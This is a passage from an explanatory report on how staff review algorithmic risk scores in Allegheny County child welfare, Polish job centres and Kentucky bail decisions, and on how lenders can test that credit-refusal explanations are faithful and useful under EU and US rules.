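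Staff have this choice only for some reports, because the county must investigate others, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse. The tool is for "general protective services" reports, which cover matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 kinds of data from public records, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, so the teacher could be right about the hungry boy even if his family scores 3. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because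 a family can attract repeated reports without any serious abuse.

Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day and can't read every record. What they see depends on the score and the children's ages:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Close the report |
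| Anything else | The score | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and the department says they regularly do. In the tool's first years, the rule covered only high scores. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

The investigators who visit families never see the score. Their findings can therefore serve as a partial check on the screeners' decisions.

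### Zeros in the database

The fault was in the live database queries, some of which wrongly returned zeros. As a result, the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Screeners who opened the family's record would still see the correct history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores that staff had seen. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017, covering 19 months before the tool and 17 months with it. After they removed reports that had no score or left staff no choice, 11,802 remained. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some differed by more than 12 points.

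| Reports, by what the screen displayed | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---:|
| "Mandatory" label, right or wrong | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff closed 43% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. They closed 34% of all reports with that label, so they must have closed less than 34% of the correctly labelled ones.

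Staff did better when the score was too low. They investigated about the same share of reports that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score the screen displayed. Scores that were too high made less difference to them, except at the top of the scale. Fear of blame may explain part of this, since closing a report on a child in danger can end in a death, while an unnecessary visit mostly burdens the family. The rules also favored investigating, because staff needed a supervisor only to close a high-scoring report.

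Investigators' decisions suggest that the screeners were often right. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and whom staff had chosen to investigate, compared with 15% of the other families.

### Did anyone notice the wrong scores?

Staff may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the call and the family's records would have produced much the same pattern, because the correct score was also based on those records.

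Staff still gave the tool some weight. After it arrived, the share of reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those with a correct removal score of 18 or more. The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as it can. Staff seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several, which limited the damage when it was wrong. That is good for families, but it's weaker evidence that people can recognise a faulty score.

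De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Screeners had time to look at the caller's account, which the model didn't use, and the raw records, which the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to decide without it. Nobody knows whether people hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, would do as well.

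The tool didn't explain its scores. If the screen had listed the data behind each score, a screener might have seen "earlier reports: 0" when the file contained six, and reported the fault. But she might also have trusted the list and never opened the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible, and the only way to find out which would happen is to test screeners on the same errors with and without the list.

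Working without an explanation also annoyed staff. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners for a 2022 study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises. The screeners didn't know which data the model used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly changed data to find out. Although De-Arteaga and colleagues found in the records that screeners were free to disagree with the score, some felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

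### Racial gaps with and without the staff

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported that screeners had made the tool's results less racially unequal. The county then told them that it used different data for its own analyses, partly because the identifier they had relied on sometimes counted a child more than once. They repeated the work with data from the county, and the number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these results for the corrected data:

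| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

With the original data, the gap had been 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it, so the correction did not change the main finding.

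The simulation's cutoff probably doesn't explain why the tool alone produced a wider racial gap than staff did. The simulation's figures correspond to investigating every child whom the tool rated high risk, or 58% of all children, which is more than staff investigated. One could object that the county never proposed to let the tool decide alone, and a stricter cutoff would have produced a different gap. As a rough check based on the paper's counts, if the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the gap staff produced.

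The correction did overturn a result about accuracy. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using it were right for 46.5%. On the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also doubt that accuracy is a fair test, because it measures how well screeners predict foster care, and screeners are trying to judge something else. For example, the hungry nine-year-old may need help other than foster care.

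### The county's case for the tool

The county makes a different comparison. It wants to know whether staff with the tool treat Black and white families more equally than staff without it, and it cites three studies that found they do:

| Study | Place | Reduction in the racial gap in investigations |
|---|---|---:|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) | Allegheny County | 32% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) | Allegheny County | 46% |
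| Grimon and Mills (2022) | Larimer County, Colorado | 50% |

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because staff using the tool can have a smaller gap than either staff or the tool alone. The sizes of the reductions are harder to reconcile, because in the corrected data the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points, or about 9%. Differences in method explain some of this. Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports that the tool didn't affect to estimate how the gap would have changed without the tool. They also compared children with similar scores. Among the highest-risk reports, they found that the gap fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Even if the gap had fallen to zero at every score, an overall gap would have remained, because Black children more often receive high scores.

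Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, two of the Rittenhouse study's three authors, belonged to the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Their involvement doesn't make the study wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the Colorado trial, which also had the better design. Grimon and Mills randomised access to a score, so other changes at the agency can't easily explain the result. Their later paper, *Better Together?* (2025), reports that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

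### How staff use scores now

Allegheny County still uses the tool and describes it as a support for professional judgement. Its description of the score has become vaguer. The county now says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but according to the department's 2024 review, the model predicts removal by a judge. A screener who treats a score of 19 as a measure of harm may give it too much weight.

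The department also planned to train new screeners in how the tool works and to give staff feedback on overrides that improve or weaken their decisions. Feedback could help, but the county would first have to know which overrides were wrong. Telling screeners only that they had departed from the score would teach them to agree with the score.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the rest. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model put too much weight on a family's past and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, though they did not object to such tools in principle.

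This is the opposite of automation bias, and it isn't obviously good. The caseworkers' complaint about context is fair, but a team can make the same complaint about any score it dislikes. A score that almost never changes a decision can do little harm or good.

### Polish job centres: under 4% changed

Poland's scheme for sorting job seekers into three profiles used eight facts from each person's registration, such as age and education, and 16 answers from an interview. Staff had to fit what people told them into set options. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 possible answers. If a man was caring for his sick father and had also lost his driving licence, staff would have had to record just one of those problems.

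In early statistics reported by AlgorithmWatch, staff rejected the resulting profile in just under one in 100 cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the rate of corrections below 4%.

Staff didn't agree with the system 96% of the time. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm seldom corrected it. It attributes their reluctance partly to government policy and to how the offices were run. Staff also worked around the system without openly overriding it. For example, a counsellor who thought someone belonged in the second profile could enter answers that would put him there, and the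 log would record that she had accepted the software's result.

The override rate therefore understated how much staff disagreed with the system. Many already distrusted it and needed a safe way to act on that distrust. A regulator who looked only at the log might have concluded instead that staff were too trusting and sent them for training on automation bias.

No reviewer could have fixed the system's deeper problem. The law said a profile should suit a person's needs, but the ministry set the formula so that about 60% of people would land in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the split to 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that these shares reflected decisions about how to divide the money for job programmes. A counsellor might know that a woman needed training but be unable to offer it because she was in the third profile. Moving her to the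 second would give her access, but if enough counsellors did this, they would disrupt the ministry's budget. The government abolished profiling after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have decided which data the system could use.

### Kentucky: judges who went back to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found in a 2018 study that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect but gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency that measured compliance only in the first months would have been wrong about how judges would use the score in the long run.

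Overrides in Kentucky also made outcomes more unequal. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the score was introduced, for two reasons. Judges more often overrode a low or moderate rating when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely than judges elsewhere.

The second reason can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Judges in county A follow 90% of recommendations, and judges in county B follow 60%. If 80 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants are in county A, judges will release 84 white defendants and 72 Black ones. Auditing each judge separately would reveal no disparity, so auditors also have to compare override rates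 between offices.

### Why some staff override and others don't

The Allegheny and Polish systems both left the decision to a person, but the jobs around that decision differed:

| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call and the full county records | An interview with the job seeker |
| Time | Enough to look at the records | Often too little to consider a profile in detail |
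| Extra work for disagreeing | A supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report | A justification for any changed profile |
| Likely blame | For missing a child in danger | For a changed profile that someone later questions |
| Limits set from above | As many investigations as the agency can afford | Planned shares of people in each profile |

Screeners need information independent of the score, since a screener who saw only the score could not have corrected for the zeros. But such information isn't enough on its own, because Polish staff spoke with the person they were profiling, which Allegheny's screeners usually can't do, and still changed very few profiles.

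Extra work doesn't explain the difference on its own either. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, arguably a bigger obstacle than a written justification, but staff still closed a third of the "mandatory" reports. One possible reason is that if a child is harmed after a report is closed, the screener shares the blame with the supervisor who approved the closure. A Polish counsellor had to defend any change to a profile herself, but was unlikely to be asked why she had left a profile unchanged.

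Before launch, managers can ask who would have to answer for a bad outcome after an override, and who would have to answer for the same outcome if the reviewer had followed the system. If reviewers would be in trouble only after an override, most will learn to agree with the system. Kentucky's judges may instead risk more blame for following the tool than for overriding it. A judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice can end up in the newspaper if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who detains someone harmless will rarely hear about it. That would fit the judges' drift back to old habits, though it doesn't prove that fear of blame caused it.

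Three cases from different countries and fields can't show how much each condition matters. An agency could learn more by varying one condition at a time. For example, it could require a written reason for overrides in half of its offices and compare how the two groups handle the same planted errors.

### When nobody learns the right answer

If Allegheny staff close the teacher's report, no investigator visits. The boy may be fine, or he may be in danger and never come to the county's attention again, so nobody can tell whether closing the report was right.

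This leaves a large gap in the evidence. Suppose 100 families have scores that are too low. Staff investigate 60 of them, and investigators open a case for 32. The county's records would not show how many of the other 40 families needed help. If none did, staff found every family that needed help. If all 40 did, staff found only 32 of 72, or 44%.

Even when a family is visited, an opened case doesn't prove that the screener was right to worry. The investigator may have opened it because of the same long history that worried the screener, and both could be mistaken. The outcome the model predicts also depends on the agency, because a judge is unlikely to order a removal if nobody has investigated. Stapleton and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for caution about accuracy.

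Comparing decisions before and after the tool's introduction can mislead, because something else may have changed in the same month. Randomly choosing which staff see scores, as in Larimer County, solves that problem. Deliberately showing some staff wrong scores would directly test whether they override them, but De-Arteaga and colleagues rule this out as unethical because it could leave a real child in danger.

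Researchers can instead use outcomes that are recorded whether or not the agency investigates a family. Grimon and Mills used hospital treatment for injuries. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that they found access to the score reduced the racial gap in these injuries by 56%. But a hungry child may never go to hospital, so this measure misses much of the neglect the hotline is meant to find.

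Before launch, an agency can instead run a planted-error test on old reports, putting zeros in the database as the real fault did. Experienced staff would first have to read each full file, including what happened later, and agree on the right decision. Their answers would be opinions, and reports that had led to an investigation would have much fuller files than those that staff had closed. The agency would still learn whether a wrong score changes its screeners' decisions if it gave a second group the same reports with the correct scores and compared the two groups.

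## Credit refusals: testing an explanation before release

Allegheny County's tool gives its screeners a score without reasons, but lenders in the EU and the United States must usually explain a refusal to the applicant. The applicant may know something the lender doesn't, such as that a missed payment in the file isn't hers. Before releasing a scoring system, a lender should therefore check that the reasons it will send are the ones that lowered the score, and that applicants can use them.

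### What European lenders must explain

The leading EU case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to suspect a mistake. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her in practice.

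The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it she may see.

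The words "actually applied" rule out a letter that gives plausible but untrue reasons, so a company needs some way of knowing that its reasons are true. The Dutch data protection authority gave practical advice on this duty in draft guidance in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft describes two kinds of explanation. Companies should offer everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. Anyone who asks should also get a personal explanation that covers the data used in their case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the outcome.

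Under the draft, an organisation that wants to use a model nobody can explain well must determine before deployment whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, so details may change. The ruling and the draft both concern fully automated decisions. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

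### What American lenders must explain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" doesn't count as a specific reason.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires the stated reasons to be the principal ones and to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help her. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

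The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human review. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the score fell in a grey band and a loan officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. A bank that allows human override therefore has to record what its officers relied on, or it can't write an accurate refusal letter.

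On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how these duties apply to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, issued in 2022, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for refusing credit, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), it told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms if the real reason wasn't on it.

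The duty to explain a credit refusal remains, because it rests on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, but according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the changes concern other matters, mainly removing a test for unintended discrimination. Burlingham notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that federal banking agencies have also adopted more flexible guidance on managing model risk.

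### One refusal, two correct explanations

Accuracy turns out to be a looser standard than it sounds, even for a model simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 3 × income in thousands of euros + 2 × years of credit history − 20 × missed payments

and approves anyone who reaches 150. A shop assistant earns €30,000, has five years of credit history and has missed one payment. Her score is 90 + 10 − 20 = 80, so the lender refuses her.

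To say how much each factor contributed, the lender has to compare her with someone. The contribution of a factor is its weight times the difference between her value and the other person's. Here are the results for two reasonable comparisons:

| | Income | Credit history | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop assistant | €30,000 | 5 years | 1 | 80 points |
| Average applicant | €36,000 | 25 years | 0 | 158 points |
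| **Her contributions against the average applicant** | −18 | −40 | −20 | −78 |
| Barely approved applicant | €50,000 | 10 years | 1 | 150 points |
| **Her contributions against the barely approved applicant** | −60 | −10 | 0 | −70 |

Her main problem is a short credit history when the lender compares her with the average applicant, but her income when it compares her with someone who only just got a loan. Both sets of figures are arithmetically correct, and each adds up exactly to the gap between the two scores. The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. If the lender gave only two reasons, it could therefore lawfully send her either "credit history and missed payments" or "income and credit history".

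The barely approved applicant seems the better comparison for a refusal, because the shop assistant wants to know why she fell short of 150, and the average applicant's score of 158 has little to do with that. But this comparison has a serious drawback. Suppose her colleague earns €48,000 and his file also shows five years of history and one missed payment, but the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. He scores 134, but with a correct file he would score 154 and get the loan.

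His contributions are −6 for income, −10 for credit history and 0 for missed payments when he is compared with the barely approved applicant. Missed payments contribute 0 because that applicant has one too. The lender would give credit history and income as its reasons, and he would never learn of the error that led to his refusal. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, yet it allows a method that leaves out this one. If he were compared with the average applicant, the missed payment would lower his score by 20 points and rank second among the reasons.

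The lender can avoid the problem by also printing the data it used: an income of €48,000, five years of credit history and one missed payment. The applicant would probably spot the missed payment at once. The Dutch draft requires a personal explanation to include this data, while the American rule on reasons requires only the factors.

### Adding a counterfactual

A counterfactual doesn't require choosing a comparison, because it starts from the applicant's own file. The shop assistant is 70 points short and each extra €1,000 of income is worth three points, so she would need about €23,300 more. A lender that rounded this to the nearest thousand would tell her that an income of €53,000 would have been enough. Rescoring her file at €53,000 gives 159 + 10 − 20 = 149, so she would still be refused. At €54,000 she would score 152.

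She would also be approved with 40 years of credit history, which would give her a score of exactly 150, but knowing that is no use to her. Without the missed payment she would score only 100, so correcting that alone wouldn't be enough. Without the missed payment and with an income of €47,000, she would score 151. The lender has to choose which of these to mention, and a sensible rule is to prefer changes that the applicant could make or that might expose an error. For her colleague, the most useful explanation would be "without the missed payment, we would have approved your application".

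### Testing faithfulness by changing inputs

When a model has three factors and fixed weights, anyone can check an explanation by hand. For a model with several hundred inputs, the lender needs a tool such as SHAP or LIME to work out how much each input contributed to the score, and then has to check the tool. The most important check is to change the input that the tool identified, run the model again and see whether the score moves as it should.

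In the example, a tool that compares the shop assistant with the average applicant would name credit history as the main reason for her refusal. Testers raise her history from five years to 25, and her score rises by 40 points. Raising her income to the average adds only 18 points and removing the missed payment adds 20, so the tool named the right factor. For a real model, testers could repeat this on 500 old refusals, changing the named factor and then one picked at random. If the named factor often moves the score less than the random one, the lender shouldn't put that tool's reasons in a letter.

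This is harder when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the American non-profit research centre FinRegLab, gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. Suppose a late payment lowers the score by 5 points on a small mortgage and 40 on a large one, and the size of the mortgage alone has no effect. The lender compares an applicant who has a large mortgage and one late payment with someone who has a small mortgage and pays on time.

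SHAP, in its basic form, divides the 40 points by changing the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results:

- If the late payment comes first, it costs 5 points, and the large mortgage then costs another 35.
- If the large mortgage comes first, it costs nothing, and the late payment then costs 40.

The averages are 22.5 points for the late payment and 17.5 for the mortgage. This is a fair way to split the loss, but a letter that gave "size of mortgage" as a reason could mislead the applicant, since he would have lost no points for the mortgage if he had paid on time. FinRegLab warns that an applicant who learned of such a combination might hurry to pay down his mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

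Testers should also change related inputs together, because changing one alone can produce a credit file that can't exist. For example, someone who has been 90 days late on a payment has also been 60 days late. If testers set the 60-day count to zero but leave the 90-day count at three, the model's output may mean little.

Even a careful test of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations of the shop assistant's refusal, because both pass. It also can't detect wrong data. The missed payment recorded against the colleague lowered his score, so an explanation that names it is faithful, even though the payment isn't his.

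### Small changes and second opinions

Two nearly identical applicants should normally get nearly identical reasons. To test this, a lender can alter each file slightly, for instance by adding €100 to the income, and count how often the reasons change. It should also run the explanation tool twice on the same file, since some tools draw random samples and can give different reasons each time.

A changed reason isn't always a fault. Compared with the average applicant, the shop assistant loses 20 points for her missed payment and 18 for her income. If she earned €29,000, she would lose 21 points for her income, more than for the missed payment. The two factors were almost tied, and a lender that limits its letters to two reasons will sometimes have to choose between such close factors. It could set a rule that the letter also includes any factor within a few points of the last one listed.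 Some models also produce scores that change abruptly at a threshold. If a model deducts 40 points for any income below €30,000, people just above and just below that line should get different explanations.

Stability alone proves very little, because a tool that blamed income for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

A lender can check one tool's explanations against those of other tools. Testers run each tool on the same refusals and count how many of the top four reasons match. They need to decide beforehand what counts as a match. If one tool lists payments 30 days late and another lists payments 60 days late, the two reasons would not match under a strict count, though an applicant would see little difference.

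When tools give different explanations, testers should first check whether the tools compare applicants with the same reference group, since the choice of group accounted for the whole difference between the shop assistant's two explanations. Tools that give the same explanation may still all be wrong, particularly if they use the same method or rely on the same assumption about correlated inputs. Agreement is most informative when each tool has already passed the faithfulness test separately.

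### Scrambling the model

In another check, testers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation tool on the same refusal again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have reflected what the model learned.

In the example, testers might replace the weights 3, 2 and −20 with 5, 0.5 and −3. The shop assistant's contributions, measured against the average applicant, should then change from −18, −40 and −20 to −30, −10 and −3, making income the main reason. If the tool still gave her credit history as the main reason, with the same figures, its explanation would be based on something other than the model, perhaps just how unusual each of her values was. Testers should repeat this with many random sets of weights, because one set may leave the order of the reasons unchanged. Decision-tree models have no comparable list of weights, but testers can shuffle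 the records of who repaid and retrain the models on the shuffled data.

This test takes little effort and catches only gross failures. A tool that got the sign of every contribution wrong would pass, because its wrong answers would still change when the weights did. The test is most useful for ruling out tools early, before anyone spends time on the other tests.

### Whether a counterfactual holds

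Counterfactuals are simpler to test, because the lender can check each one by running the model. For each change a letter would mention, the lender makes exactly that change in the file and rescores it. It should use the figures as rounded for the letter, or it will miss errors like the €53,000 above. Rescoring takes a computer almost no time, so the lender can test every letter before posting it rather than a sample, and a pass mark below 100% would be hard to defend.

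A counterfactual that is valid on the day of the decision may not hold later. Suppose the shop assistant is earning €54,000 three years from now. By then she has eight years of credit history, and her score is 162 + 16 − 20 = 158. If the lender has raised its cutoff to 160, it will refuse her again. The letter should therefore say that the result applies to the past decision, and the lender could add how long it expects to keep the current rules.

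Rescoring also doesn't show whether a change is possible. An applicant can't acquire 35 years of credit history, and one who takes a better-paid job may lose points for having just changed employer. Developers can write rules to exclude impossible suggestions, but these should apply only to the advice given to applicants, because changes that nobody could make are sometimes the most revealing to the lender. PPC Land recounts a Finnish case from the Dutch draft in which a man asked why an automated system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A lender should run these counterfactuals on its own model before release.

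### Asking applicants what they understood

The tests so far need no applicants, and a lender could pass them all with a letter that nobody understands. The Dutch draft quotes "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of a bad explanation. The authority prefers a version that says plainly that the lender refused the application and that the amount requested was the most significant factor. The draft also cites an Amsterdam ruling against vague words such as "may" and "possibly", and recommends a layered explanation, with a short overview first and the details a click away.

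It is harder to check whether people can act on an explanation than whether it is plainly worded. A lender could recruit 300 people who have recently applied for credit and ask each to play an applicant who has never missed a payment. It would then send them a refusal based on a file that wrongly shows one missed payment. One group of 100 would get only the main reasons, another would get the reasons and the data used, and the third would get a counterfactual as well. The lender would ask each person why they were refused and what they would do next, and count how many would ask for the missed payment to be corrected. With groups of this size, differences of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

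The test should also record harmful misunderstandings. For example, an applicant refused because of "length of credit history" might understand the words but wrongly conclude that taking out three credit cards would help. The American rules would allow the lender to use that phrase without further explanation.

Participants playing a refused applicant may read the letter more carefully than someone who has just lost the chance to buy a car, or less carefully because they have nothing at stake. A more basic limitation is that they can only be tested on what the letter tells them. If the lender falsely cited income, they could answer every question correctly and still be misled. The comprehension test therefore belongs at the end, when testers already know that the reasons are true.

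### FinRegLab's tests on credit card models

FinRegLab ran several of these tests on tools that lenders can buy or download. It worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to build four models for deciding credit card applications. The models ranged in complexity from a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula) with more than 40 inputs to a neural network trained on several hundred.

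The researchers then applied tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, as listed for the full white paper by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They added open-source tools such as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which scrambles one input at a time to see how much worse the model's predictions become. Nobody had a complete and correct explanation of the complex models to compare the answers with, so they judged the tools by three qualities:

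| Quality | What FinRegLab wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Can the tool reliably identify inputs that matter to the model's prediction? |
| Consistency | Do different tools name the same inputs for the same model? |
| Usability | Does the information help a lender or consumer do something, such as improve the chance of approval? |

The fidelity test changed the inputs that each tool had identified and compared the effect with that of changing other inputs, either chosen at random or closely correlated with the identified ones. The best tools passed because changing the inputs they identified moved the prediction more. With the worst tools, changing the identified inputs had less effect than changing others and sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. A lender using one of those tools could unknowingly send thousands of letters with the wrong reasons.

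The best tools generally did well on both simple and complex models. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, so the choice of tool matters most for the models that lenders are least able to check by eye. Many tools based on SHAP performed well, but some didn't, possibly because developers implemented it and sampled the data differently. A lender's use of SHAP is therefore not evidence that its reasons are accurate.

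Tools with high fidelity also tended to agree with one another more, though they still differed on complex models. Much of the disagreement came from inputs that carry nearly the same information. When the researchers grouped payments 30, 60 and 90 days late under "delinquency", agreement improved substantially. Lenders already group inputs this way in their letters, and FinRegLab thinks the practice matters even more for machine learning, where each input has only a small effect. "Delinquency" is easier for an applicant to understand than three technical counts, but she can't tell from it which payment the lender means, so the letter should also give the date and the creditor.

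No tool was best at every task. The study also found that an accurate diagnosis didn't necessarily show lenders how to repair a model. In an earlier workshop paper under the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported that dropping the inputs that contributed most to differences between demographic groups, as companies had suggested, made the models much less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated methods that searched through many alternative models did better, probably because they considered a wider range of inputs.

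These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. A tool can beat randomly chosen inputs by finding factors that matter, but American law requires lenders to give the principal ones. A tool that usually named the third, fifth, eighth and tenth most important factors out of several hundred might do well in the comparison and still produce an inaccurate letter. The fidelity and consistency tests also don't measure whether applicants would have understood the reasons. The study covers four credit card models and tools that were on the market by 2023, so a lender would have to repeat the tests on its own model and would probably find FinRegLab's method more useful than the ranking of the tools.

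### Can an attribution reveal a wrong decision?

Feature attribution shows which inputs moved a score, but not whether the score should have moved. The missed payment on the shop assistant's file has an attribution of −20 whether she missed it or a stranger did. Finding the mistake takes knowledge from outside the model. The applicant can usually supply it when the file is wrong, but perhaps nobody can when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the shop assistant is exceptionally careful and would have repaid every cent. If all her data are correct and the model applied its weights properly, no attribution can show that the refusal was a mistake.

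The Dutch authority is also sceptical. According to PPC Land, its draft cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Companies may have to add information that the tools don't supply, and the authority's view is that no technique yet seems sufficient for opaque models. This doesn't contradict FinRegLab, which tested whether tools could find important inputs, which is much easier than giving an applicant everything she needs to check a refusal.

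Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by researchers from some 30 universities and companies. They argue that explaining an opaque model after the fact is a paradox. Such explanations typically come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original or estimates which inputs matter. If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, or call it opaque. If it doesn't, its explanations are unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful they are. The researchers would rather have experts verify and certify how well a system performs, or use models that people can understand directly.

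The argument is right about complete explanations, but a refusal letter needs much less than that. An explanation tool can be wrong about many details of a model and still correctly identify the two factors that led it to refuse one application. The lender can test this by changing those factors and rescoring the application. Certifying the model's performance doesn't replace the letter. If experts establish that a model is right 95% of the time, the colleague with a stranger's missed payment on his record still doesn't know that he is among the other 5%.

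Their preference for understandable models deserves more weight in lending. With the three-factor formula, the lender can calculate the reasons exactly, without an explanation tool. Most of the tests above become almost trivial, though the lender still has to choose the comparison and check that applicants understand the reasons. The formula may also be less accurate. Blattner and colleagues found in the workshop paper that the more complex models generally did better than the simpler ones, both at prediction and on measures of disparity between groups. A lender that chooses a complex model should be able to show how many more people it serves correctly, because applicants will get less reliable explanations.

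Afroogh and colleagues also draw on Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Systems that let users interact and explore improved understanding the most but were the least common. A lender could let a refused applicant change her own figures on a web page and see the new result. The colleague could set his missed payments to zero and see the refusal become an approval. Some lenders would object that people could use the page to work out the formula and game it. Under the Dutch draft, a risk of manipulation can justify limiting an explanation only if the risk is concrete and demonstrable, and it can't justify withholding the explanation altogether.

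All these tests assume the lender wants to know the truth. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a developer can make explanations hide the real reasons for a model's decisions. A regulator should therefore be able to run its own tests on the model in use, rather than rely only on the lender's results.

### When a language model gives the reasons

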